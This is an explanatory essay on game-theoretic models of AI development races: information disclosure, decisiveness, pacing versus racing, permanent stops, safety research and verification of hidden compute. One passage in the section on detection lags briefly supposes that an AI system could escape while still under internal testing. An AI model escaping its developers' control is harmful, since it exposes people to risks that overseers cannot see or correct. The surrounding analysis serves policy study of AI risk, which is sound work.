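At µ = 1.5 and an enmity (e) of 1, the risk is 25% under ignorance, 50% when capabilities are private and 52% when they are public. At e = 0.5, the risks are 0%, 33% and 30%. Ignorance is the safest state in both cases, but public capabilities become safer than private ones when enmity falls below about 0.85. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety is Δ/e, so halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles it, up to the ceiling. When capabilities are private, it rises by only a third, from x/2 to x/1.5.

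Lower enmity doesn't always favour openness, though. At µ = 5, private information is safer at both levels of enmity. The risk is 5% with private information and 19% with public information at e = 1, and 3% and 10% respectively at e = 0.5. With private information, a dangerous winner has to be a weak team, so both teams must be weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/µ². With public information, the two teams only need to be close in capability, and the chance of that falls more slowly, as 1/µ. Armstrong and colleagues find that public information can be safer only when both µ and e are low.

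### From two teams to five

Adding three more teams, with µ still at 1.5, gives these risks:

| | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 25% | 70% | 0% | 40% |
| Own capability only | 50% | 75% | 33% | 58% |
| All capabilities | 52% | 75% | 30% | 54% |

The increase is largest when the teams know nothing. A small cut in safety still raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, but the team now wins only one time in five, so its carelessness harms it less often. When everyone's capability is public, adding teams also shrinks the expected gap between the best two.

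However, extra teams can make the race safer if capabilities are private and µ is high. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because five teams are unlikely to all be weak. With public information, the same change raises the risk from 10% to 22%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most useful way to change the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. They think splitting teams up would help only in special circumstances, and only if the new teams could forget each other's capabilities.

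### Why ignorance comes out safest

Somebody always builds the AI in this model. A team can take every precaution, but it can't stop or agree with its rivals to stop. This matters most in the close races that make public information look so harmful. Suppose enmity is 0.2, as in the pause model, and the leader has a known lead of 0.1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so it expects a payoff of 0.5 and its rival expects 0.4. If both took full precautions, they would get 1 and 0.8. If nobody built anything, each would get 0.9 on the same scale. Both teams would prefer either alternative to the race, and knowing that the race is close would give them a reason to seek one, but they can't do so in the model. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams might make agreements to escape a dangerous equilibrium, but they don't include such agreements in the mathematics.

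The teams also choose only once. They know each other's capabilities at the start, but they can't see a rival cut corners and then respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists the model among static games for this reason. In that paper's own model, where two firms continually adjust their speed, hiding capabilities makes a careful pace harder to sustain.

The results also depend on restricting enmity to values between 0 and 1, which means that no team would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues note that some teams might hate each other that much, but don't analyze the case. Extending their equations to two teams with e = 2 and µ = 1.5 gives a risk of about 63% with no information, 67% with private information and 52% with public information, so having no information is no longer safest. A team that far prefers disaster to defeat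 will abandon all precautions if it thinks that might let it win. When capabilities are public, the team can see when it would lose even without precautions, and the leader needs to give up only enough safety to ensure that its rival can't win.

The last assumption is easy to miss. The highest score wins for certain, however small the margin. The 2018 forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* describes this as a cliff. If two teams are level, an infinitesimal cut in safety turns a loss into a win, and the prize for winning is never infinitesimal, so there is always a reason to cut a little more. The post replaces the cliff with a slope, on which spending more on capability only makes winning more likely. A team should then move resources away from safety only if

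(relative fall in the chance that its AI is safe) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins).

Suppose a small cut in safety spending lowers the chance of a safe AI by 1% of its current value and raises the chance of winning by 2% of its current value. The cut is worthwhile only if the team expects a rival's victory to be worth less than half as much to it as its own. If the rival is much more careful than the team, the rival's victory is worth more to the team, and may even be worth more than the team's own, in which case the team should spend more on safety.

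The cliff also explains part of the effect of ignorance in the 2013 model. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability can't tell whether a small cut in safety will put it ahead, so it already sees its chance of winning as rising gradually with each cut. The difficulty of predicting the winner is part of what protects people in that case, and a race can be unpredictable for other reasons too.

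### When luck also matters

Armstrong and colleagues published the model in a journal in 2016, with an abstract that made its practical lessons conditional on the results surviving in more realistic models. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, tested whether they would. Their article, in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, keeps most of the earlier set-up for two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. Capability is again uniform between 0 and µ, safety again reduces performance one for one, and enmity has the same meaning. But the state with the better performance no longer wins for certain. If it leads by d, it wins with probability

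1/(1 + exp(−m × d)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, any lead becomes certain to win, and the states' strategies become those of the 2013 model.

They solve the game for the same three levels of knowledge. Risk nearly always rises with decisiveness, because when decisiveness is low, giving up safety hardly improves a state's chances of winning. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability (private information). Whether public information is safer than private information depends on m. With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6.

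The case of two rivals who know they are exactly equal shows why the result changes. In the 2013 model, both drop all precautions. In the new model, cutting safety by ε raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4, which adds mεse/4 to its expected payoff. The cut also lowers that payoff by ε/2, because the state would have won half the time anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of s = 2/(me). With e = 0.9, safety is 0.11 at m = 20, 0.22 at m = 10 and 0.44 at m = 5, and at m = 2 both states take full precautions. A little luck therefore removes much of the danger of a close race. Luck is less reassuring to a weak state that doesn't know how strong its rival is, so safety rises more slowly when capabilities are private. Openness keeps its advantage in lopsided races, where the weaker state learns that it has little to gain from cutting corners.

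A race with an m of 6 is already quite decisive. If two equally capable states compete and one drops all its precautions while the other keeps all of them, the one without precautions wins 99.8% of the time. Above that point, openness may also do little harm. With the same µ and e, the 2013 formulas, which describe the limit of perfect decisiveness, give a risk of about 49.5% whether information is private or public. In this example, the argument for secrecy therefore applies only to races that are highly decisive but still partly determined by chance.

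Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The loser may run dangerous tests during the race, or finish its own system afterwards. They model overall safety as a weighted average of the two states' safety levels, with the winner's weight anywhere from 1 down to one half. As the loser's weight grows, each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution and relies more on the other's. If neither state knows its capability, e = 0.9 and the weights are equal, each chooses only 55% of the safety it would have chosen if only the winner's safety mattered (unless its safety is at the ceiling). Some weak states become more careful, because their choices now matter even if they lose, but in the cases the paper examines this is outweighed by the incentive to rely on the other state, and the risk rises in all three states of knowledge.

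### Four historical races

To illustrate the model, Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four historical cases by whether capabilities were public and how large the gap was:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private** | South African nuclear programme: low risk | Intercontinental missile race: high risk |
| **Public** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

South Africa built its nuclear weapons in secret, assembling the first in 1979 and five more by 1990. Its rivals didn't know how far behind they were and didn't start programmes of their own in response. The Soviet Union, by contrast, launched Sputnik in public view in October 1957. The American government, which had not treated its own satellite programme as urgent, then revived a delayed project and put a satellite in orbit within four months.

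The missile race shows the danger of secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up, then discovered in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, states such as Argentina and Brazil could see how far behind the nuclear powers they were, and most such states chose not to compete.

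These cases fit the model only loosely. The missile race was largely about numbers, and its high risk came more from the size of the arsenals than from careless engineering. The model cannot represent Khrushchev's boast, because its states may lack information but never receive false information. It also leaves out the option of not racing, which most states under the treaty chose. The cases show that both openness and secrecy can precede a rush, which counts against the view that one of them is always safer. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, not as a test.

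Their account of the atomic bomb fits the mathematics more closely, because it follows a single race as it became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast how long the work would take. Spending on the Manhattan Project soared, and it went ahead with its first test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Nobody can measure m directly, so Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how certain the participants sounded. This is weak evidence, because governments that are about to spend enormous sums on a weapon have other reasons to sound certain.

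### Publishing or hiding capability results

The two models lead to different advice. Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to share what they know about their capabilities when both µ and enmity are low, and to keep it secret when either is high. They add that secrecy can damage trust, making an agreement harder to reach if the teams need one. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that states would also find a mutual pause easier to sustain if they were less certain who was ahead, but they have not added this to their model.

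Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that whether to publish capabilities depends on the stage of the race. While nobody knows which approach will work, publishing is safer because it stops states that wrongly think they are behind from taking risks to catch up. Once the path is clear and a small lead is likely to decide the race, secrecy may be safer. They also warn that hype itself can do harm, since a government that wrongly believes progress is fast and certain will treat the race as more decisive than it is. In their 2022 forum summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI companies were publishing capability results while still investing significantly in safety, which the 2013 model would not predict. They attribute this to uncertainty about how the technology will develop, but low enmity or the wish to protect a reputation could also explain it. They end by asking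 readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including theirs.

Both models assume that a weaker side will take fewer risks when it learns that it is far behind. Whether it does may depend on how hostile the sides are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy technologies before learning how to make them safe, finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival holds back unless it catches up with the leader. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a related model by Eoghan Stafford and others shows that a larger gap makes a race more dangerous when the sides are very hostile. Proving to a bitter rival that it is far behind might therefore make it desperate. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest combining disclosure with transfers or shared technology, so that a laggard has something to gain by staying out of the race.

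Publication can also change capabilities, which both models treat as fixed. Rivals can learn from a benchmark score how good a system is, while a paper on methods also helps them build one. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.4 and its rival 0.2, with e = 1. In the 2013 model, the leader chooses complete safety once these figures are announced. If the rival also learns enough from the announcement to reach 1.0, the lead shrinks to 0.4 and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 60%. Even demonstrating a system without explaining its methods can give rivals some help in building one, as the release of o1 did. Advice from these models therefore applies to disclosing how capable a system is, and only with great caution to disclosing how it works.

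Neither model lets the players decide what to reveal. A leader that expects to be far ahead would want to prove it, because it could be more careful if its rival gave up. A leader that suspects a close race would want to keep quiet, but rivals who understood this would take silence as a sign that the race was close. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure and espionage to future work.

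## Races in which each side can see and answer the other

What a government learns about its rival's capability soon goes out of date. In static models of safety choice, players cannot react to each other's moves. AI development takes years, so a company that speeds up while its rivals hold back receives the temptation payoff T only until they notice and respond.

Suppose the two countries in the original weapons game receive their payoffs every year and can change course at any time. Both start by refraining, and each will build for good once it sees the other build. A country that starts building gets 1 a year until the other notices and −1 a year after that, compared with 0 a year if it keeps refraining. If it discounts the future at 10% a year, building is better than refraining only if the detection lag, the time the other country takes to notice, is longer than about seven years. Building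 would still be the dominant strategy in a game that lasted a single year, but restraint can be stable in a long game if the detection lag is short enough.

This example is still too simple for AI. In it, a country that cheats gains no lasting lead, and no disaster can end the game for both countries.

### Racing ahead of safety

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, includes both possibilities. They wrote it in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, that the firms can't influence. If g is 0.5, the threshold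 rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability.

There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm rises above it, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disaster arrives, and it depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, not on the weaker firm's capability. For example, a hazard of 0.75 lasting one unit of time gives a 53% chance of disaster. If the leading firm pauses above the threshold, the risk continues until the threshold catches up with its capability, because the dangerous system still exists.

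Until a disaster happens, firm 1's profit is exp(αA₁ − βA₂), where A₁ and A₂ are the two firms' capabilities. The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, with no finishing line or single prize. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Pacing here means developing at exactly speed g. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, profits grow at a rate of 1 if both firms race, 0.5 if both pace, and 1.5 for a firm that races while its rival paces.

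### When firms race and when they pace

If two firms are level with each other at the threshold and both race instead of pacing, they gain (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth, which is 0.5 in the example, but they also accept the hazard. A constant hazard lowers the value of future profits just as an equal rise in the discount rate would, so the hazard can be compared directly with the gain in growth. If the hazard is below 0.5, both firms prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing.

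No agreement to pace can last in that case. Whatever its rival does, a firm that races forever does at least as well as it would if both raced, because the risk is the same and the rival can't be further ahead.

A second cutoff determines whether a firm should slow down when its rival always races. Suppose the firm is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold. If it slows to speed g, both firms stay safe until the rival draws level. Slowing lowers its profit growth by (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example; β drops out because the rival moves at the same speed either way. So if the hazard is above 1, the leader does better to slow down, even though its rival won't.

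The two cutoffs create three regimes. The table shows one hazard from each, with a discount rate r of 3. The values are expected future profits, discounted to the present, per unit of current profit.

| Hazard | Both race forever | Both pace forever | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

The middle regime resembles a stag hunt. In the third regime, two firms that are exactly level might still race forever, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose profit without making anyone safer. But a firm that plans to race in all circumstances would have to race even when it is ahead and would rather slow down. Its plan therefore cannot be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every threat and promise must be worth carrying out if the occasion arises.

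The table compares only two of the possible patterns of behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the firms are patient enough, they may take turns, with one developing riskily while the other waits. Both can earn more this way than by pacing safely, so cooperation between firms does not guarantee safety for everyone else.

Danger would probably grow as firms left safety further behind. To allow for this, Fudenberg and Koh summarize a rising hazard by its effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to the firm. In one of their examples, the hazard starts at zero and rises by about 3.2 per unit of time that the firms race, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The two cutoffs then apply to the effective hazard. Impatient firms care less about the dangerous later stages of the race, so their effective hazard is lower and they are more inclined to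 race.

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms then gain less from racing. At g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. But racing firms also move above the threshold more slowly, which keeps the hazard lower. When the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g gets to 1.

The unit of time in the model is arbitrary. If firms discount profits at 10% a year, then r = 3 means that one unit lasts 30 years, and the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 correspond to hazards of about 1.7% and 3.3% a year. Profits would grow by only about 3% a year when both firms race. If everything ran ten times as fast, the cutoffs would be about 17% and 33% a year. Firms would accept such risks because they would lose only their own future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to support if firms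 also cared about the losses to everyone else.

### Starting above the threshold

Two firms that are already past the safety threshold face a harder choice, because pausing means giving up growth while remaining in danger until safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.75, both prefer to pause only if they are no more than about 0.04 units above the threshold. A pause from that distance lasts about 0.085 units of time, or two and a half years on the 30-year scale.

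When one firm is ahead, the pacing equilibrium lets the trailing firm race until it catches up. Meanwhile, the leader pauses or paces if it is close enough to the threshold. A trailing firm that races at full speed is therefore not necessarily breaking an agreement, and its progress creates no danger until it overtakes the leader.

Whether the leader waits for the laggard to catch up depends on what it expects the laggard to do afterward. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with an effective hazard of 0.9, the leader is at the threshold and 0.1 units ahead. Waiting is worthwhile if the leader expects the laggard to join it in pacing. But if it expects the laggard to keep racing, waiting and then racing is worth 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. That small loss is enough to make the leader refuse to wait, although both firms would prefer to pace.

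### How the threat of renewed racing sustains pacing

In the middle regime, firms can sustain pacing with a grim trigger, the threat to race forever if either one speeds up. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to racing whenever the hazard is below the second cutoff. With a hazard of 0.75 and instant detection, a firm that speeds up never gets ahead, because its rival matches its speed immediately, and its payoff falls from 0.40 to 0.36.

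Fudenberg and Koh show that this works for many kinds of profit function, as long as the hazard never rises above the second cutoff. Two firms that start tied at the threshold can then pace forever if and only if both prefer pacing to mutual racing at every level of capability they pass through. The threat of punishment stays strong because the race has no end, whereas in the model by Abraham and colleagues it weakened as AGI approached. If the first firm to reach some level of capability could shut out its rival for good, a firm near that level would have less to fear from punishment.

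### When the rival notices too late

Companies keep new models in-house for months, so in the last part of the September paper Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a lag, L. A firm that races in secret gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react, and keeps it because the rival can't go faster than full speed.

With a hazard of 0.75 and the other numbers as before, racing in secret beats pacing if the lag L is longer than about 0.27. At that lag, the cheater gains a lead of 0.13, which makes its profits about 14% higher than in a race between equals for as long as the race lasts. On the 30-year scale, 0.27 units is about eight years, so a lag of a few months would not make secret racing the better choice. If everything ran ten times as fast, the limit would be just under ten months.

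The lag matters only in the middle regime. When the effective hazard is below the first cutoff, firms won't pace even if they detect cheating almost at once. When it is above the second, a firm wouldn't want to race even if its rival never noticed, so pacing is possible at any lag. Between the cutoffs, a firm could benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress, because its rival would then have less reason to fear a hidden lead. Openness makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual racing from a level start remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag.

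The assumption that only released models create risk is doubtful, since an AI system could escape while a company is still testing it. A firm that raced in secret would then face the danger before it earned any money from its faster progress. That would weaken the temptation to cheat, but a firm that cheated anyway would expose everyone else to a risk they couldn't see.

### When stopping is permanent

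*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) studies two firms, each of which advances at full speed until it stops and can never start again. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from having it. It is as if a disaster would happen at some unknown level of capability, which the leading firm might reach at any moment. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over, and they continue to profit from what they have built.

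If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a ceiling. Suppose the firms are level and one considers going a little further while its rival stays where it is. It should continue until the proportional gain in its profits no longer exceeds the hazard, and the capability at which that happens is the ceiling. A firm that reasons this way is too optimistic, because its rival is in fact still advancing. Even so, no equilibrium goes beyond the ceiling, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and then want to stop too.

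The lower limit is the point where a monopolist, whose rival never made any progress, would stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress, so the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

Perfect visibility ensures that the race ends, but two firms that care only about profit may end it very late. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm's market share depends on its lead, and a lead of one unit gives it 73%. The hazard starts at 0.2 and doubles every 1.7 units. A monopolist would stop at a capability of about 1.9, after running a 44% risk of disaster. In the equilibrium they construct, both firms go all the way to the ceiling of about 3.5, running a 78% risk of disaster on the way.

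### When news of a stop travels slowly

The ceiling depends on each firm seeing at once that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next assume that the news takes a random time to arrive. In their main example, the hazard is a constant 1 and a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of only 0.5, so with instant news both firms would stop immediately. With the discount rate at 0.1 and β at 0.25, the payoffs for each unit of current profit are:

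- both stop immediately: 10
- both race forever: 1.18
- stop first, with a rival that never stops: 0.74

If the news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, stopping first is worth less than racing forever. There is then an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although there are also better equilibria in which both stop. If the news arrives faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still rather stop second, because it gains a small lead while it waits for news. They may therefore delay stopping, but Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected delay is short when news is fast.

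A lag of 15 is very long when racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. Stopping is so much better than racing in this example that the firms need very little information about each other. They would need more if they were less patient. If they discounted the future ten times as heavily, the longest average lag they could tolerate would fall from 15 to 1.5.

### A rival that may never stop

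Each firm in this example knows that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then drop this assumption, which makes agreement much harder. Each firm is now rational with probability p, and otherwise is a "crazy" type that never stops. In practice, this type could be a company whose leaders see no danger or would accept any risk to win.

A rational firm that stops may find that its rival continues, which leaves it with 0.74 instead of the 1.18 from racing. Whether it takes that chance depends on p, which measures its trust in the rival. If the news takes 2 units of time to arrive on average, there are three zones:

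- **Low trust (p below 8.7%).** No firm ever stops in any equilibrium.
- **Medium trust (8.7% to 17.4%).** Rational firms may all stop at the start, or they may never stop. Both are equilibria.
- **High trust (above 17.4%).** Two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. At p = 50%, the chance that they do is at most 4.4%.

Trust doesn't remove the risk that the rival is the type that never stops. If it is, the race continues until disaster, whatever the rational firm does. The percentages are low because mutual stopping is worth more than eight times as much as racing in this example, so even a small chance of it is attractive.

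The first threshold applies when two rational firms plan to stop at the same moment without waiting for proof. Each may be tempted to go on until it learns that the other has really stopped. The second threshold applies to a firm that stops first and hopes the other will follow. Faster news has opposite effects on the two, as the thresholds for different average lags show:

| Average lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
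|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 7.3% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1.25 | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% |

When a firm is slow to learn whether its rival has stopped, waiting for proof is dangerous because disaster may strike first. A firm that trusts its rival enough therefore stops without proof. Faster news makes waiting safer, so each firm prefers to let the other stop first, and the plan to stop together fails. If news is faster still, a firm is willing to stop first because a rational rival will soon follow.

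Suppose trust is about 8.3%. If the average lag is above about 2.3, the firms can stop together. If it is between about 0.56 and 2.3, they can't stop either together or one first, and they race until disaster. Below about 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

The example doesn't show that better monitoring is usually harmful, because the reversal happens only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. With trust above 12%, firms can stop at every speed of detection in the table. With trust below about 5%, no speed is fast enough to let them stop. A modest improvement in monitoring could still backfire between rivals that have little confidence in each other, especially if it led them to replace a plan to stop on a fixed date with waiting to see what the other does.

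### Whether a pause ends the danger

The July paper assumes that the danger ends when a firm stops development, while the September paper assumes that it persists until safety has caught up. The first assumption fits if the main danger is that some future training run will produce an uncontrollable system, since stopping before that run avoids it. The second fits if criminals can misuse a model that already exists, since halting development doesn't remove that danger.

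At the end of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider what would happen if the danger persisted for good and safety never improved. A firm that stopped would still face the current hazard, so only the additional hazard from further progress would matter to it. It should stop when the proportional gain in its profits is no more than

(increase in the hazard from further progress) / (discount rate + current hazard).

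Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 and each further unit of progress adds 0.05 to the hazard. If the current hazard is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.25, and a firm whose profits would grow by 0.1 should stop. If the current hazard is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.05, and the same firm should continue. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because a firm that already expects disaster has little future profit to protect. Firms far above the safety threshold in the September paper refuse to pause for the same reason. A government that wants developers to slow down may therefore need to convince them both that the danger is serious and that safety can still catch up.

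The papers also differ on whether a firm that stops development can later resume it. The July model doesn't allow this, and its ceiling would no longer hold if it did. Firms might race past the ceiling because each expected the other to restart. However, being able to resume could also help them stop earlier, since each could threaten to restart if the other continued. The September paper depends on such threats.

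Both models have two evenly matched firms that know the hazard and agree on it. Fudenberg and Koh say that the reasoning behind the ceiling extends to more firms, but only if they can all see each other stop. They also suspect that stopping first would be less effective if the runner-up's technology added to the danger, because its exit would make the race safer for the remaining firms and might encourage them to go further. Disagreement about the hazard would do more damage, since one unworried player is again enough to start a race. In the September model, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.3 prefers racing to pacing even if its rival puts the hazard at 0.75.

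### When waiting brings learning

In the September model, safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms do. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, the rivals are two states that learn how to use a dangerous technology by waiting. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of moving up a level each round. In each round it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it has reached the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. At the highest level the technology is perfectly safe, so waiting brings a state closer to safe deployment, but its rival may win in the meantime.

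*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard holds back if it has little chance of success or is only moderately hostile. A very hostile laggard that is not too far behind gambles on deploying something it doesn't yet understand, because that is its only chance of success. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance more safely, and the shared risk would fall. The leader, knowing the laggard may gamble, may also hurry to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

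Stafford and his co-authors also find that safety research can increase the overall risk. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. The outcome depends on the risk of the most powerful version:

| Risk of the most powerful version | What the states do in the safest equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Both deploy it at every stage |
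| About 17% to 20% | The laggard waits, and both deploy it if they draw level |
| Above about 20% | Both wait, and deploy the weaker version if they draw level |

Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would make each deployment safer, but it would also lead both states to stop waiting. Reducing it further would help, because neither state could become any more reckless. Hostile states may already be deploying their most dangerous versions, in which case any reduction would make them safer.

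Fudenberg and Koh reach a more favourable conclusion about safety research, since faster progress in it supports pacing in their model. There, research raises the threshold for every firm, which lets them develop faster without risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, partial progress makes a reckless option tolerable without making it safe. The case for research that establishes how far development can safely go is therefore stronger than the case for research that makes an unsafe system slightly less likely to fail, at least where rivals would otherwise have waited.

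### What rivals can verify now

A rival can respond only to cheating that it knows about. Fudenberg and Koh suggest monitoring companies' internal models with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company and follow its unreleased research. They mention METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which published a pilot assessment of the risks from companies' internal AI agents in May 2026. Such evaluators could shorten the detection lag between companies that let them in, but not for a company or government that refuses, or for a project they don't know about.

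Computing power leaves more physical traces. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement of an agreement into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and they consider the first two technically manageable. Inspectors could watch known facilities and, as a last resort, shut them down. New chips are easy to track because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them.

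Hidden chips are the weak point in monitoring a rival. Koopmanschap and Barten measure facilities in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. In one test, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. A facility with 1,000 H100s can look like a hospital or an office building from outside, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. The estimate that facilities are mostly detectable down to 10,000 H100s rests on a single analysis and assumes nobody is trying to hide them. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

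Sales records narrow the gap. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest. That would leave about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough and generous upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Researchers have also begun to check less obvious hiding places. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), nobody had seriously investigated whether states could detect data centres on the seabed, and it was unclear whether such centres could be large enough to train the most advanced models.

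Inspectors can know where chips are without knowing how they are used. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which would give inspectors raw evidence of how its owner uses it. The method applies only to chips the owner has declared.

These limits matter more as developers learn to do more with fewer chips, because the facilities that inspectors need to find become smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what either would do after discovering a violation. They estimate how large a facility must be for investigators to find it, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models need to know how long finding it would take. Discovering a hidden cluster after two years might be soon enough to deter cheating in a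 slow race but far too late in a fast one.

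## Moves the simple models leave out: talk, deals and sabotage

A government that discovered a hidden computing cluster in a rival country could speed up its own research, but it could also complain in public, offer a bargain, cut off trade or attack the cluster. In most of the models so far, players can influence a rival only by choosing how fast or how carefully they work themselves. Adding other moves can make restraint stable in a game that would otherwise end in a race, but it can also make restraint fail where it would otherwise have held.

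### How a small fear spreads

Two players who know they are in a stag hunt ought to be able to reach its good equilibrium. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how players can fail to reach it when neither is quite sure of the other.

In their model, two countries simultaneously decide whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. Building has a cost c, which may be money, political trouble or the leader's own reluctance. A country that builds alone gains a bonus b from its superiority, so it gets b − c. A country that refrains while the other builds loses d. If both build, each loses its own c. A country whose cost is between b and d is in a stag hunt, while building is the dominant strategy for a country whose cost is below b. Each country knows its own cost, but only the odds of each possible cost for its rival.

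A country that expects its rival to build with probability p should build if

c ≤ (1 − p)b + pd.

Suppose d is 10, b is 0.4, and each country's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Then 5% of possible rivals are committed armers, meaning they build whatever the other country does. A country facing that 5% risk should build if its own cost is below 0.88, and 11% of possible countries have costs that low. But if 11% build, the cutoff rises to about 1.46, which covers 18%. Repeating the calculation gives 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%, all before anyone has built anything. In the only equilibrium, both countries always build, even though both would be better off if neither did and, about 90% of the time, neither is a committed armer.

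Making committed armers rarer doesn't help. If b is 0.02, building is the dominant strategy for only one possible rival in 400, and everyone still builds. Fear spreads this far whenever, for every cost c, the chance that a rival's cost is c or lower is at least c/d. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. It fails if low costs are rare enough. Suppose the chance of a cost of c or lower is (c/8)² instead of c/8, and b is again 0.4. One possible rival in 400 is still a committed armer, but the fear now spreads only from 0.25% to 0.29% of possible countries. In one equilibrium, both countries then hold back more than 99% of the time, though everyone building is also an equilibrium.

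So a few fanatics are dangerous only if enough other leaders are nearly as willing to arm and spread the fear. Fudenberg and Koh's July model looks more hopeful because its firms are either rational or unstoppable, with none in between. Baliga and Sjöström make the same point about an earlier model by Andrew Kydd, in which states are either greedy or only want security.

The spiral also requires both countries to be unsure of each other's costs. If one country's cost becomes public, the other knows whether it has anything to fear. In the first example, there would then be an equilibrium in which both countries refrain about 85% of the time. One side could therefore do a lot to prevent a race by making its own intentions clear, even if its rival's stayed hidden.

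### When cheap talk restores restraint

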